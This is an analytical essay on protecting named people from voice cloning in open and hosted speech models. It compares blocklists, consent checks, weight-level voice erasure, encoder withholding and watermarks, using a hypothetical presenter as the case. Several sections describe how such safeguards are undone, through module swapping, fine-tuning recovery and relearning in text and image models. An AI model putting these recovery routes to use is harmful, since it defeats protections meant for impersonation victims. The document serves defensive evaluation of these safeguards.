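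$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the retained clip scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The AUC is the share of pairs, each made of one retained clip and one protected clip, in which the retained clip scores higher. A tie counts as half a pair. Suppose three retained clips score 0.90, 0.86 and 0.80, and three protected clips score 0.84, 0.70 and 0.62. The retained clip scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, all except 0.80 against 0.84, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. An AUC of 1 means the two groups' scores don't overlap, and 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish the groups.

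The AUC is only meaningful alongside the average similarities. It is 0.5 both for a model that copies everybody and for one that copies nobody. It can also reach 1 when the model offers no protection. If the retained clips scored 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 and the protected ones 0.87, 0.86 and 0.85, the groups would be perfectly separated and the AUC would be 1, but all six clips would probably be good imitations.

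### One protected voice

| Version of StyleTTS2 | Similarity, retained | Similarity, protected | Word error rate, protected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.87 | 0.88 | 2.72% | 0.47 |
| Real filter | 0.63 | 0.63 | 2.57% | 0.50 |
| Perfect filter | 0.87 | 0.63 | 2.57% | 0.90 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.85 | 0.77 | 2.62% | 0.71 |
| Teacher-guided, triplet loss | 0.85 | 0.74 | 2.85% | 0.74 |
| Encoder-guided | 0.88 | 0.77 | 3.00% | 0.79 |
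| Encoder-guided, triplet loss | 0.87 | 0.48 | 7.86% | 0.95 |

The real filter lowered similarity for the protected speaker to 0.63, exactly as the perfect filter did. It failed because it did the same to everybody else, so a customer of this service would almost always have got a stranger's voice back. Lertpetchpun and colleagues conclude from the AUC of 0.50 that the real filter provides little privacy, but the similarity scores don't support that.

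The filter flagged surprisingly many people, given how low two strangers should score. The perfect filter always replaces a protected speaker's voice with another person's, so its score of 0.63 is roughly what this verification model gives two strangers, far below the 0.86 threshold. But the filter had many recordings of the protected speaker to compare with each reference. If one high score was enough to trigger a swap, each extra recording added another chance of a false match, which would explain the result. Microsoft also notes in the code that the best threshold depends on the dataset. It trained the model for verification on VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews, while the team ran it on clean audiobook readings.

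The real filter's results therefore show what happens when somebody copies a threshold from example code without checking it. A provider would notice within an hour that almost no customers were getting their own voice, and would raise the threshold or store one averaged embedding per person. The team says the threshold needs tuning but didn't test a tuned filter.

The perfect filter also helps in interpreting the other rows. If 0.88 represents a faithful copy and 0.63 a stranger's voice, then encoder-guided and teacher-guided retraining, both at 0.77, moved the protected voice 44% of the way to a stranger's. On VoiceBox, the original teacher-guided method covered 87% of the equivalent distance. The gap may be partly because Kim and colleagues retrained all of VoiceBox, whereas the changes to StyleTTS2 were confined to one module.

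In the earlier version of the study, the team counted a score of 0.77 as "effectively neutralizing target voice cloning" because it is below the verification threshold of 0.86. This seems much too generous. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), which uses WavLM embeddings to check how varied some synthetic voices are, reports a similarity of 0.853 for two clips of the same person and 0.605 for clips of two strangers. If those figures come from the same version of WavLM (the stranger figure fits well), genuine recordings of one person would often score below 0.86. An average of 0.77 could then include many clips that a family member would recognise.

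Adding the triplet loss to the encoder-guided method lowered similarity to 0.48, well below the level of a stranger, and raised the AUC above the perfect filter's. It also made the speech worse. The transcriber got about one word in 13 wrong, and UTMOS, an automatic estimate of how natural listeners would find the speech on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.29 to 3.38. The team suspects that the loss pushed the style vectors outside the range of natural voices, which the decoder had never learned to handle.

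Slurred speech in an unfamiliar voice is of little use to an impersonator, so the protected speaker may not mind. But a customer whose voice the model misidentified as the protected speaker's would get the same slurred speech. Anybody experimenting with the model would also be able to learn from the slurring whose voices are on the list.

The perfect filter's AUC is only 0.90 because some strangers happen to score high on this verification model and some good clones score low. A method can exceed 0.90 by making protected clips unnaturally different from their references, as the triplet loss did. A family already won't recognise a stranger's voice as their relative's, so making a clip even less similar than that adds no protection, and this version's AUC of 0.95 doesn't mean that it protects better than a perfect filter.

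The team repeated the test with a protected speaker who was not in the training data. The encoder-guided method with triplet loss reached an AUC of 0.99, which the team takes as a sign that unseen speakers are easier to suppress. That may be right, since a model usually copies the voices it was trained on more faithfully. But each figure comes from a single speaker, and the unseen speaker was easier from the start, with an AUC of 0.59 on the original model, against 0.47 for the other speaker. The speech was also worse, with a word error rate of 9.15% and a naturalness score of 2.29.

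### Fifteen voices, then a hundred

The table shows the AUC for speakers from the training data as the list grew:

| Version of StyleTTS2 | 1 speaker | 15 speakers | 100 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real filter | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Perfect filter | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Teacher-guided, triplet loss | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Encoder-guided | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
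| Encoder-guided, triplet loss | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

Weight-level erasure became much less effective as the number of voices grew. With 15 voices, the triplet loss no longer helped the encoder-guided method. With 100, the best version reached only 0.64, and the teacher-guided versions barely distinguished protected voices from others.

The models still copied some protected voices and failed to copy some retained ones. With 100 protected speakers, the encoder-guided version scored 0.81 for protected voices and 0.83 for retained ones. If every clip were either a faithful copy or a completely different voice, these averages would mean that the model replaced about 29% of the protected voices and 17% of the retained ones, though many clips are probably somewhere in between. The triplet loss lowered the protected score to 0.72, but it also lowered the retained score to 0.78, so honest customers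 got less faithful copies.

Lertpetchpun and colleagues attribute the decline to crowding. Voices overlap, and the more of them a model must suppress, the more likely each one is to closely resemble a voice it doesn't have to suppress. Crowding would hurt the triplet loss in particular. For example, if two protected voices, Anna's and Ben's, have styles at 0 and 1 on a scale and the model's output is at 0.4, a training example that uses Anna as the voice to avoid pushes the output towards Ben, and the next example, with Ben as the voice to avoid, pushes it back towards Anna.

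Another possible cause is that the model got less training on each voice. Half of the examples in every experiment used a protected speaker's recording, so each protected voice's share of the examples fell from 50% with one speaker to 0.5% with 100. The study reports only one training length, 60,000 steps, so its results may partly reflect how little training the model got on each voice. On VoiceBox, ten speakers needed a long run before the retained voices recovered. A longer run with 100 speakers would help separate the two explanations.

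The perfect filter doesn't deteriorate as the list grows because it is assumed to identify every speaker correctly. A real filter would get worse, since longer blocklists produce more wrongful hits, but probably more slowly than the retrained models. VoxWatch missed 5% of listed speakers and wrongly flagged 2.4% of other people with 50 names on the list, or 16.1% with 500. At those error rates, a filter that replaced voices in StyleTTS2 would have an AUC of about 0.88 with 50 names or 0.82 with 500, assuming that missed speakers' clips score like the original model's copies and wrongly flagged speakers' clips score like strangers. These estimates are rough because they apply error rates from celebrity interviews to audiobooks. Even so, the margin over 0.64 is wide enough that a properly tuned filter would very likely have beaten every retrained model at 100 speakers.

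Results were slightly better for 15 speakers outside the training data than for 15 inside it, with a best AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.77. The encoder-guided method with triplet loss achieved the 0.81, but its word error rate on protected speakers was 18.17%. Without triplet loss, its AUC was 0.78, almost the same as for speakers in the training data.

### Does the substitute sound like someone else on the list?

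A model can avoid Anna's voice by producing Ben's, which is no improvement if Ben has also asked for protection. The AUC misses this because it compares each clip only with its own reference. The team therefore devised Forget Set Similarity (FSSIM), which compares a generated clip with every protected speaker and takes the average or the maximum:

$$\text{Avg-FSSIM} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\mathrm{Sim}(x,f), \qquad \text{Max-FSSIM} = \max_{f\in F}\,\mathrm{Sim}(x,f)$$

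$F$ is the set of protected speakers and $x$ is the generated clip. Suppose the user supplied a recording of Anna, and the clip scores 0.62 against Anna, 0.71 against Ben and 0.88 against Carla. The maximum is 0.88, so the clip may well pass for Carla, even though the average of 0.74 looks harmless.

| Version of StyleTTS2 | Average, 15 speakers | Maximum, 15 speakers | Average, 100 speakers | Maximum, 100 speakers |
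|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Perfect filter | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Encoder-guided | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Encoder-guided, triplet loss | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The team reads the high maximums as persistent leakage of protected identities, but the measure doesn't distinguish no protection from perfect protection. The original model, which copies everyone on the list, scores no worse than the perfect filter, which copies none of them, and with 15 speakers the original's average is better. The scores are therefore little help in judging the methods in between.

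The average fails because a faithful copy of Anna resembles only Anna, so her one high score almost disappears among the 14 ordinary ones. The maximum fails because some of the perfect filter's substitute voices score 0.91 or more against somebody on the list, even though they belong to real people who are not on it. Either the voices are that close, or the verification model is too coarse to separate them. Crowding probably contributes, since the maximum rises from 0.91 to 0.94 with the longer list, but it is hard to believe that 15 randomly chosen people include near-doubles of so many strangers.

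A second verification model could help settle this. If it matched the same pairs, the voices would probably be close. If it matched different pairs, as happened when Kato ran two models on generated voices, the scores would mostly be errors. Listeners could also compare the highest-scoring pairs. Lertpetchpun and colleagues did neither, and they acknowledge using one speech model, one collection of recordings and one verifier. That verifier ran the real filter and also scored the results, so its errors affect both.

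### What stays in the open model

Lertpetchpun and colleagues changed the weights with open models in mind, but they did not test whether anyone could undo the change, and they list recovery attacks as future work. StyleTTS2 gives an attacker some unusually simple options. Its unchanged style encoder still turns a recording of a protected speaker into an accurate style vector. The retrained diffusion module produces the same kind of vector, so a user might be able to skip that module and pass the encoder's vector straight to the decoder.

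The user could instead download the original StyleTTS2, which is public, and copy its diffusion module into the edited model. Only that module was changed, so this would restore the original exactly. Retraining one module keeps the side effects small, but it also makes clear which part to replace. VoiceBox was harder to restore this way because the retraining changed weights throughout the network and Meta never published the original.

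### Requests that arrive one after another

In the StyleTTS2 tests, the team had all the protected speakers' recordings from the start. Providers, however, receive removal requests over months or years, and on VoiceBox, erasing a second speaker's voice brought the first speaker's voice back. Kim, Kang and colleagues compared CORTIS, their remedy for this problem, with several other ways of handling three requests in turn.

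Two of them add a restraint to Teacher-Guided Unlearning. Update normalisation penalises the total change in the weights since the last request. Selective fine-tuning changes only the 30% of weights that matter most for forgetting the new speaker. A third method, TIES merging, erases each speaker separately from a copy of the original model and then combines the changes. The table shows similarity after the third request:

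| Method | Speaker 1 | Speaker 2 | Speaker 3 | Retained voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.721 | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.649 |
| Sample-Guided Unlearning | 0.233 | 0.101 | 0.192 | 0.315 |
| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.603 | 0.546 | 0.180 | 0.582 |
| With update normalisation | 0.638 | 0.555 | 0.106 | 0.580 |
| With selective fine-tuning | 0.553 | 0.434 | 0.110 | 0.548 |
| TIES merging | 0.396 | 0.177 | 0.563 | 0.552 |
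| CORTIS | 0.172 | 0.148 | 0.124 | 0.557 |

Kim, Kang and colleagues base their thresholds on scores for pairs of real recordings. They count a protected voice as forgotten if it scores below 0.32, and retained voices as preserved if they score 0.46 or above. Only CORTIS meets the thresholds in every column. With Sample-Guided Unlearning, no forgotten voice ever returned, but by the third request the model could hardly copy any voice.

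Update normalisation was meant to stop the model from drifting, but speaker 1 still returned to 0.638, slightly higher than without it. Apparently even a small change to the weights can bring a voice back if it is in the wrong direction. This fits the idea that erasure adds an exception to a general ability that remains in the model. It also suggests that the protection may not survive even a small amount of further training.

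Even without the projection that controls the direction of each change, CORTIS kept the scores for speakers 1 and 2 at 0.334 and 0.397, well below those under the plain teacher-guided method, so the projection doesn't explain the whole gain. The choice of weights may have helped, and so may shorter training. CORTIS used 10,000 steps for the first speaker, but only 1,000 for each later one, at a tenth of the learning rate. The teacher-guided method used 10,000 steps at the full rate every time, which gave it many more chances to relearn old voices. Kim, Kang and colleagues did not test that method on the shorter schedule, so the table probably overstates how much of the gain comes from CORTIS's more elaborate techniques.

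Each request may change 30% of the weights. Kim, Kang and colleagues measured the overlap between the selections for the five speakers with the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both selections divided by the number in either. The values ranged from 0.049 to 0.197, and they take this as evidence that each speaker gets a largely separate part of the network. Two random selections of 30% would score about 0.18, so the least overlapping pairs overlap clearly less than chance would predict, but the most overlapping pairs do not. Only three selections of that size fit into a model without sharing any weights, which also limits how long this can work.

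The measurements are also rather noisy. CORTIS summarises each speaker's training run as a fixed number of directions that later changes must avoid. With 20, 30 and 40 directions, similarity for retained voices after three requests was 0.568, 0.476 and 0.557. There is no obvious reason for the middle setting to do worst. If the dip is chance, a second run could shift any of these scores by nearly 0.1, which is more than most of the methods differ on retained voices.

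At the rate Kim, Kang and colleagues measured, repeating Teacher-Guided Unlearning for everyone on the list would take about four months by the hundredth request, compared with 3.5 hours for a CORTIS update on the same two processors. A provider could save time by processing requests in batches, but people would have no protection while they waited, whereas the provider can add a name to a blocklist in seconds.

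Nobody has tested CORTIS on more than five speakers or on any model other than VoiceBox, and the speakers tested all had distinct voices. To protect 100 people whose requests arrived one at a time, it would have to succeed where retraining StyleTTS2 failed, and do so without the earlier speakers' recordings to check against.

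## The measures under hosted access, open weights and fine-tuning access

Suppose a radio presenter called Nora discovers that a listener has cloned her voice, and asks the providers of speech models to stop anyone from doing it again. Her regional station keeps years of her programmes online, so anyone can get a clean reference recording. She may not be famous enough for a blocklist of prominent people. What a provider can do for her depends on whether people use its model through its servers, download it, or train it further.

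The table shows what would remain of each measure under each type of access. Entries marked M are measured results, usually from other speakers and sometimes from another model. Entries marked I are inferences from how the measure works.

| Measure | Hosted access | Open weights | Training through a provider's service | Training on downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the encoder | Customers get only the provider's own voices (I) | A part is missing, but a search of one model's voice settings produced imitations that passed verification 51.7% of the time (M) | Depends on what customers may train (I) | Users can train on Nora's programmes instead (I) |
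| Consent check | Testers beat one check by playing old audio (M) | Gone (I) | Can cover the training recordings too (I) | Gone (I) |
| Input blocklist | With 500 names, missed 5% of listed speakers and flagged 16.1% of others (M) | Gone (I) | Can screen the training recordings too (I) | Gone (I) |
| Output filter | At a strict threshold, a verification model missed 17% to 57% of clones (M) | Gone (I) | Still works (I) | Gone (I) |
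| Steering with TruS | Similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.477 (M) | Gone (I) | Needs a new average speaker for each trained model (I) | Gone (I) |
| Weight-level erasure | VoiceBox, 10 voices: similarity fell from 0.708 to 0.169 (M). StyleTTS2, 100 voices: AUC of 0.64 at best (M) | Same results until the user changes the model or disguises the recording (I) | Erasing a second voice brought the first back to 0.612 (M); other training might too (I) | 15 minutes of audio per voice raised similarity to 0.735, one minute did not (M) |
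| Watermark added during or after generation | THRIVE identified the right customer for 93.2% of clips after everyday processing and 39.4% after reconstruction (M) | Gone (I) | Still works (I) | Gone (I) |
| Watermark in the weights | P2Mark's message survived nine of twelve kinds of damage (M) | Stays unless the user replaces the decoder (I) | Probably stays if the decoder is frozen (I) | Further training removed a similar mark from a text model (M) |

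### Hosted access: a second layer behind the filter

When a model runs on the provider's servers, only the provider can switch a measure off. If the blocklist catches an upload of Nora's voice, erasing her voice from the weights makes no difference to that request, so erasure could help only when the blocklist misses an upload.

Suppose the filter misses 5% of Nora's recordings, and a model retrained to erase her voice would still copy it from 10% of her recordings. If the two failed independently, 5 uploads in 1,000 would produce a clone, compared with 50 for the filter alone. But such a model also seems to depend on recognising the protected speaker, so a clip of Nora with a heavy cold might get past both. If the model failed on half of the recordings that the filter missed, 25 in 1,000 would produce a clone. None of the erasure studies tested the two together, so the benefit of combining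 them is unknown.

Erasure would also offer some protection if somebody stole the weights, because the stolen model would still be altered even without the blocklist. But Teacher-Guided Unlearning uses the original model as its teacher. A provider that erases everyone again after each request has to keep that original, and a thief who found both models would use the original.

Kim and colleagues argue that filtering is often insufficient because attackers can still recover a voice, for example by targeted fine-tuning. This is a good argument about models people can train, but a customer who can only upload a clip and download the result cannot fine-tune the model.

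This second layer can badly degrade the voices a model should keep, and it can require long retraining. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, the TruS paper, also reports that on F5-TTS, the sample-guided retraining method reduced similarity for retained voices from 0.678 to 0.290, which would ruin a cloning service. The teacher-guided method reduced it to 0.549, barely above the 0.510 for protected voices, and took nearly 18 days on two graphics processors. These figures come from a team with a rival method, and retained voices fared much better on VoiceBox, but a provider can't assume its own model would behave like VoiceBox.

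Customers who want an invented voice may also notice a difference after erasure. Kim and colleagues measured how closely the variety of speech that VoiceBox produces without a reference resembles that of real speech, with lower scores being better. Two halves of a real collection scored 164.4 when compared with each other. The original model scored 170.2 and the erased one 177.8, so the gap to real speech more than doubled.

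The provider would also have to repeat the erasure whenever it replaced its speech model. Nora's blocklist entry depends only on the verification model, so it would work with the new speech model immediately. For a hosted service, spending money on better speaker verification would probably protect her more than spending it on erasure.

### Open weights: what travels with the file

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think filters are worth releasing with an open model, although they are "trivial" for its users to disable. The same applies to consent checks, TruS and any watermark that depends on separate code. Copies of the model file keep the erasure and any watermark in the weights, and they still lack the encoder if the release left it out.

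Erasure should work as well against a casual user as it did in the laboratory, because he downloads the same weights the researchers tested. If the publisher had successfully erased Nora's voice, a listener who gave the model a recording of one of her programmes would hear his text read in a stranger's voice. He could try disguising the recording or look for an unedited copy of the model, but many pranksters would probably give up or switch to another model.

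Switching to another model is easy, which seriously limits what erasure can do for Nora. *RVCBench* alone covers 18 open-source cloning models. She would need each publisher to retrain its model, and she would have to ask before the model's release. She complained only after finding a clone, and anyone who already has the unedited model can keep it.

Leaving out the encoder protects people who have never complained, including those who don't know the model exists. Casper and colleagues discuss a related arrangement called split deployment, in which users run part of a model on their own devices and the developer keeps the rest on a server. This tends to be slow because a model that generates output in steps may have to contact the server at each step. A speech model that converts the reference recording into an embedding before generating speech would need to contact the server only once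 per voice.

A publisher could therefore keep the encoder on its own server, behind a consent check. To clone Nora, a user would have to send the server a recording of her reading a new phrase. The server would send back her embedding, and the user could run the rest of the model on their own computer. Microsoft uses a manual version of this when it tells users to contact the VibeVoice team for a new voice.

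Under this arrangement, the user could keep the embedding indefinitely and share it, so Nora couldn't in practice withdraw her consent. An attacker might also rebuild the missing part. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and that researchers don't yet know how the difficulty grows with the size of the model or of the hidden part.

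Open weights make it easier to check a publisher's claims. Kim and colleagues want erasure to be verifiable and transparent. An independent tester with the weights could generate thousands of clips from Nora's programmes, including noisy and disguised ones, and publish the results. On a hosted service, a tester who gets a stranger's voice can't easily tell whether the provider changed the weights or swapped the reference recording.

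### Training through a service and training at home

Some providers let customers train a model without giving them the weights. The provider can compare every training recording with Nora's blocklist entry, ask each speaker in the recordings for consent, and keep filtering the model's output. Casper and colleagues point out that providers can't yet reliably detect harmful training data that a customer has disguised. A disguise that audibly changed Nora's voice would also spoil the clone, but a subtler one might get past the filter and leave her recognisable.

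An honest customer could accidentally restore an erased voice. Suppose a provider has erased Nora's voice from its model, and an audiobook company trains that model on recordings of its own 20 narrators. Nora isn't one of them, so the company passes every check. Yet the training might bring back her voice, much as erasing a second speaker from VoiceBox brought back the first.

The provider could test for this by giving the model a few clips of Nora before and after training and measuring how similar the output is to her voice each time. This would require keeping recordings of her. If the similarity had risen, the provider could erase her voice again or rely on its filters. A provider that offers training therefore needs the external checks even if the erasure worked perfectly at first.

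When someone fine-tunes downloaded weights, nobody checks the recordings they train on. Kim and colleagues' recovery test restored the protected voices with 15 minutes of audio per voice, and it is the only direct test of this kind on speech described so far. Researchers have studied recovery much more thoroughly in text and image models.

### How well unlearning survives in text and image models

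Casper and colleagues found that attackers had consistently undone the leading unlearning methods for text models within dozens of training steps. Developers of more resistant methods often report that their methods withstand training on thousands of examples, but when other researchers tested these methods, the best lasted several hundred steps. The methods that lasted longest tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

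Fine-tuning can restore forgotten material even when the training data doesn't contain it. In *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for text models, training on harmless, loosely related text restored some of what the models had unlearned, and text that overlapped more with the unlearned material restored more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) disputes that a shared topic is the main cause. In its experiments, the forgotten answers came back after training on text in the same format about different people or things, but not after training on text about the same people or things in a different format.

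Some methods withstand further training much better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes one with which a model recalled only 3% of the forgotten facts after further training, compared with 23% for the closest competing method. Even when the researchers trained the model on two of five forgotten topics, its recall of the other three reached only 15% after 1,000 steps. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports that, after training on a tenth of the forgotten data, the best version stayed close to a model trained without any of it, while others recovered much more.

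In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers instead trained a new model from random weights to imitate one that had already unlearned something. The new model relearned the material substantially more slowly, presumably because it had learned to copy the old model's behaviour without the traces left in the old weights.

Image models offer the closest parallel to Nora's case, because researchers have used them to erase people. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion, an open image model, with seven different methods. They then trained each version on pictures of other celebrities and asked it for portraits of the erased ones. The table shows how often a face recogniser identified the right person:

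| Erasure method | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |

How well a method erases something is a poor guide to whether the erasure will survive further training. EraseDiff had removed the celebrities completely, yet more than two-thirds of its portraits were recognisable again after training on other people. UCE was the exception in withstanding this training. It calculates its changes directly instead of training the model, and alters only the layers that connect the words of a request to the picture. But it was less resistant to deliberate attempts to restore what it had erased. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used brief further training to bring back most of the objects and styles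 that UCE and ESD had erased.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also showed, in a simplified mathematical model, that some of what was erased will inevitably return if the new training changes the weights in directions that overlap even slightly with the forgotten ones. For example, if erasure lowered one weight by 10 and each step of unrelated training raised it by 0.1, 100 steps would undo the erasure.

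### How far this carries over to voices

Erased voices are probably easier to restore than erased facts or faces. To produce a celebrity's face from a name alone, an image model must have kept the face in its weights. But someone who clones Nora's voice supplies a recording of it with the request. Further training therefore only has to stop the model from treating her recordings differently from everyone else's, without restoring any stored memory of her.

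Casper and colleagues describe a similar problem with text. A language model that lacked knowledge of a topic could still answer questions about it when the user supplied a relevant document. Nora's programmes correspond to that document.

If the finding about format applies to speech, almost any ordinary training set would be a risk, because transcribed recordings of different people have the same format. That would fit what happened on VoiceBox, but nobody has tested the explanation there.

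Distillation might not help as much either. If a provider trained the new speech model only on other people's recordings, the model would probably still learn to copy Nora, just as the VoiceBox trained without the ten protected speakers learned to copy them. To prevent this, the provider would have to include her recordings, paired with the erased model's substitute voices. The new model would then learn the same exception for Nora, and might lose it too.

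The figure of "dozens of steps" describes text models and doesn't transfer to speech. The two VoiceBox experiments that brought voices back ran for 10,000 and 36,250 steps, though Kim and colleagues did not report the shortest run that would have worked. The success of some text methods and of UCE also shows that fragility depends on the method. Researchers have tried only a few methods on speech, so a more durable one may exist.

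How often people would bother is even less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open models among its key evidence gaps. A November 2025 update to the previous edition called the available techniques immature. A publisher could at least try to restore the erased voices before release and report the result. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a test of this kind.

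### Why public figures are the easiest to restore

Casper and colleagues leave open whether the need for training data seriously hinders people who want to undo a safeguard. For an erased voice, that data would be recordings of the person. One of Nora's two-hour programmes, half of it music, contains an hour of speech, four times what each speaker contributed to the successful recovery test. Her station's archive contains hundreds of hours, all in studio quality and recorded with the same microphone.

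The same is true of politicians, actors and podcasters. But an attacker has little to train on if the target is a man who appears only in one 20-second holiday video. The evidence from VoiceBox suggests that erasure would resist direct retraining best for people with few public recordings. It would give the least lasting protection to public figures, who are usually the first people providers add to a blocklist.

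This inference is based on two runs of one recipe. The difference between Nora and the man in the video would disappear if an attacker could restore a voice by training the model on other people's voices. For now, a publisher should not tell a public figure that erasure makes an open model safe for them. It could tell a private person that erasure may help, but that the evidence is limited.

### Recordings, work and Nora's own use of her voice

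The measures also differ in how much they require of Nora and what they prevent her from doing later:

| Measure | Recordings needed in advance | Work to add Nora | Protects people who never registered? | Can Nora clone her own voice later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent check | None | None | Yes | Yes, by reading the phrase |
| Blocklist or output filter | A short sample; the provider keeps an embedding | Seconds | No | Only if the provider exempts her |
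| TruS | One utterance; the provider keeps an embedding | No training | No | Yes, once the provider lifts the protection |
| Weight-level erasure | About 15 minutes in the VoiceBox tests | 3.5 to 29 hours on VoiceBox | No | Not with the erased model |
| Withholding the encoder | None | None | Yes | Only through the publisher |
| Watermark | None | None | Only by helping to trace a clip | Yes, with a mark in the audio |

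A fraudster needs three seconds of Nora's voice to clone it, while Kim and colleagues used about 15 minutes of audio to erase each voice. This hardly matters to Nora, who could point the provider to her archive, but a private person might have to make recordings specially. Nobody has established how little audio erasure requires, so a better method might need less.

The 3.5 hours in the table are the time CORTIS takes to handle a later request. At that rate, two graphics processors running day and night could handle 48 such requests a week. This may be manageable for a large provider if CORTIS still works with that many voices.

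Nora knew to complain because she had heard the clone. Her producer, whose voice is on the same programmes, may not know that these models exist, and so may never ask for erasure. A service that erases voices on request therefore still needs a consent check.

Nora might also change her mind. Suppose five years later she is about to lose her voice to surgery and wants a clone so she can keep presenting. A hosted service with a consent check can make one as soon as she reads the phrase. With TruS or a blocklist, the provider first has to remove or exempt her, and should verify that the request comes from her. If the provider erased her voice, it would have to run the original model for her, which is possible only if it kept a copy.

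If Nora's voice were erased from an open model, she could probably restore it by training the model on her own programmes, but so could an impersonator. An erasure method that resisted retraining would stop them both.

### The best case for each approach, and what to combine

The case for erasure is strongest when a developer intends to publish the model. Erasure is the only preventive measure that can protect a named person and still work on a stranger's computer. Someone who downloads the model and follows the instructions doesn't get Nora's voice, and would need some skill and effort to restore it. Kim and colleagues hope that erasure will allow developers to publish models that they now keep closed for fear of misuse. It could prevent much casual abuse even if determined attackers can reverse it, provided that equally good unedited models aren't as easy to find.

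External controls are the better choice when the provider keeps the model on its own servers. The provider can add Nora to the list of protected voices within seconds, correct a mistake the same day and leave everyone else's clones unchanged. A better verification model immediately protects everyone on the list more effectively, whereas a better erasure method helps nobody until the provider retrains the model. Lertpetchpun and colleagues are right that filters fail once people have the weights, but that is no reason to replace filters on a server.

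For hosted access, a sensible combination is a consent check with a new phrase for each request, a blocklist for people at particular risk, and a watermark that identifies the customer. After a credible complaint, the provider should add the affected person to the blocklist, even if they aren't famous. An output filter would give the provider another chance to catch a forged consent recording. Erasure could be a backup for a few people whose impersonation would be especially dangerous, if tests show that the other voices remain good.

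For open weights, the publisher would do best to leave out the encoder and offer new voices through its own server, with a consent check. It could put a watermark in the decoder and avoid publishing an unmarked version that fits the same model. If it wants to release the complete cloning model, it should collect removal requests beforehand, erase those voices and let outsiders try to recover them. These measures are of little use if the unedited model is already public.

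A provider that offers training as a service should check the speakers in the training recordings before training, then test the finished model with protected voices and keep filtering its output. It also has to keep the trained weights on its own servers, because a customer who can download them can run the model without any of the external checks.

No combination of these measures reliably protects Nora from someone who trains a complete cloning model at home. Erasure might delay him, and a watermark might help her show where a clip came from if he doesn't change the decoder. He can get all the recordings he needs from her archive, so the publisher's best chance to protect her is before release, when it can still keep the encoder or the whole model on its own servers.
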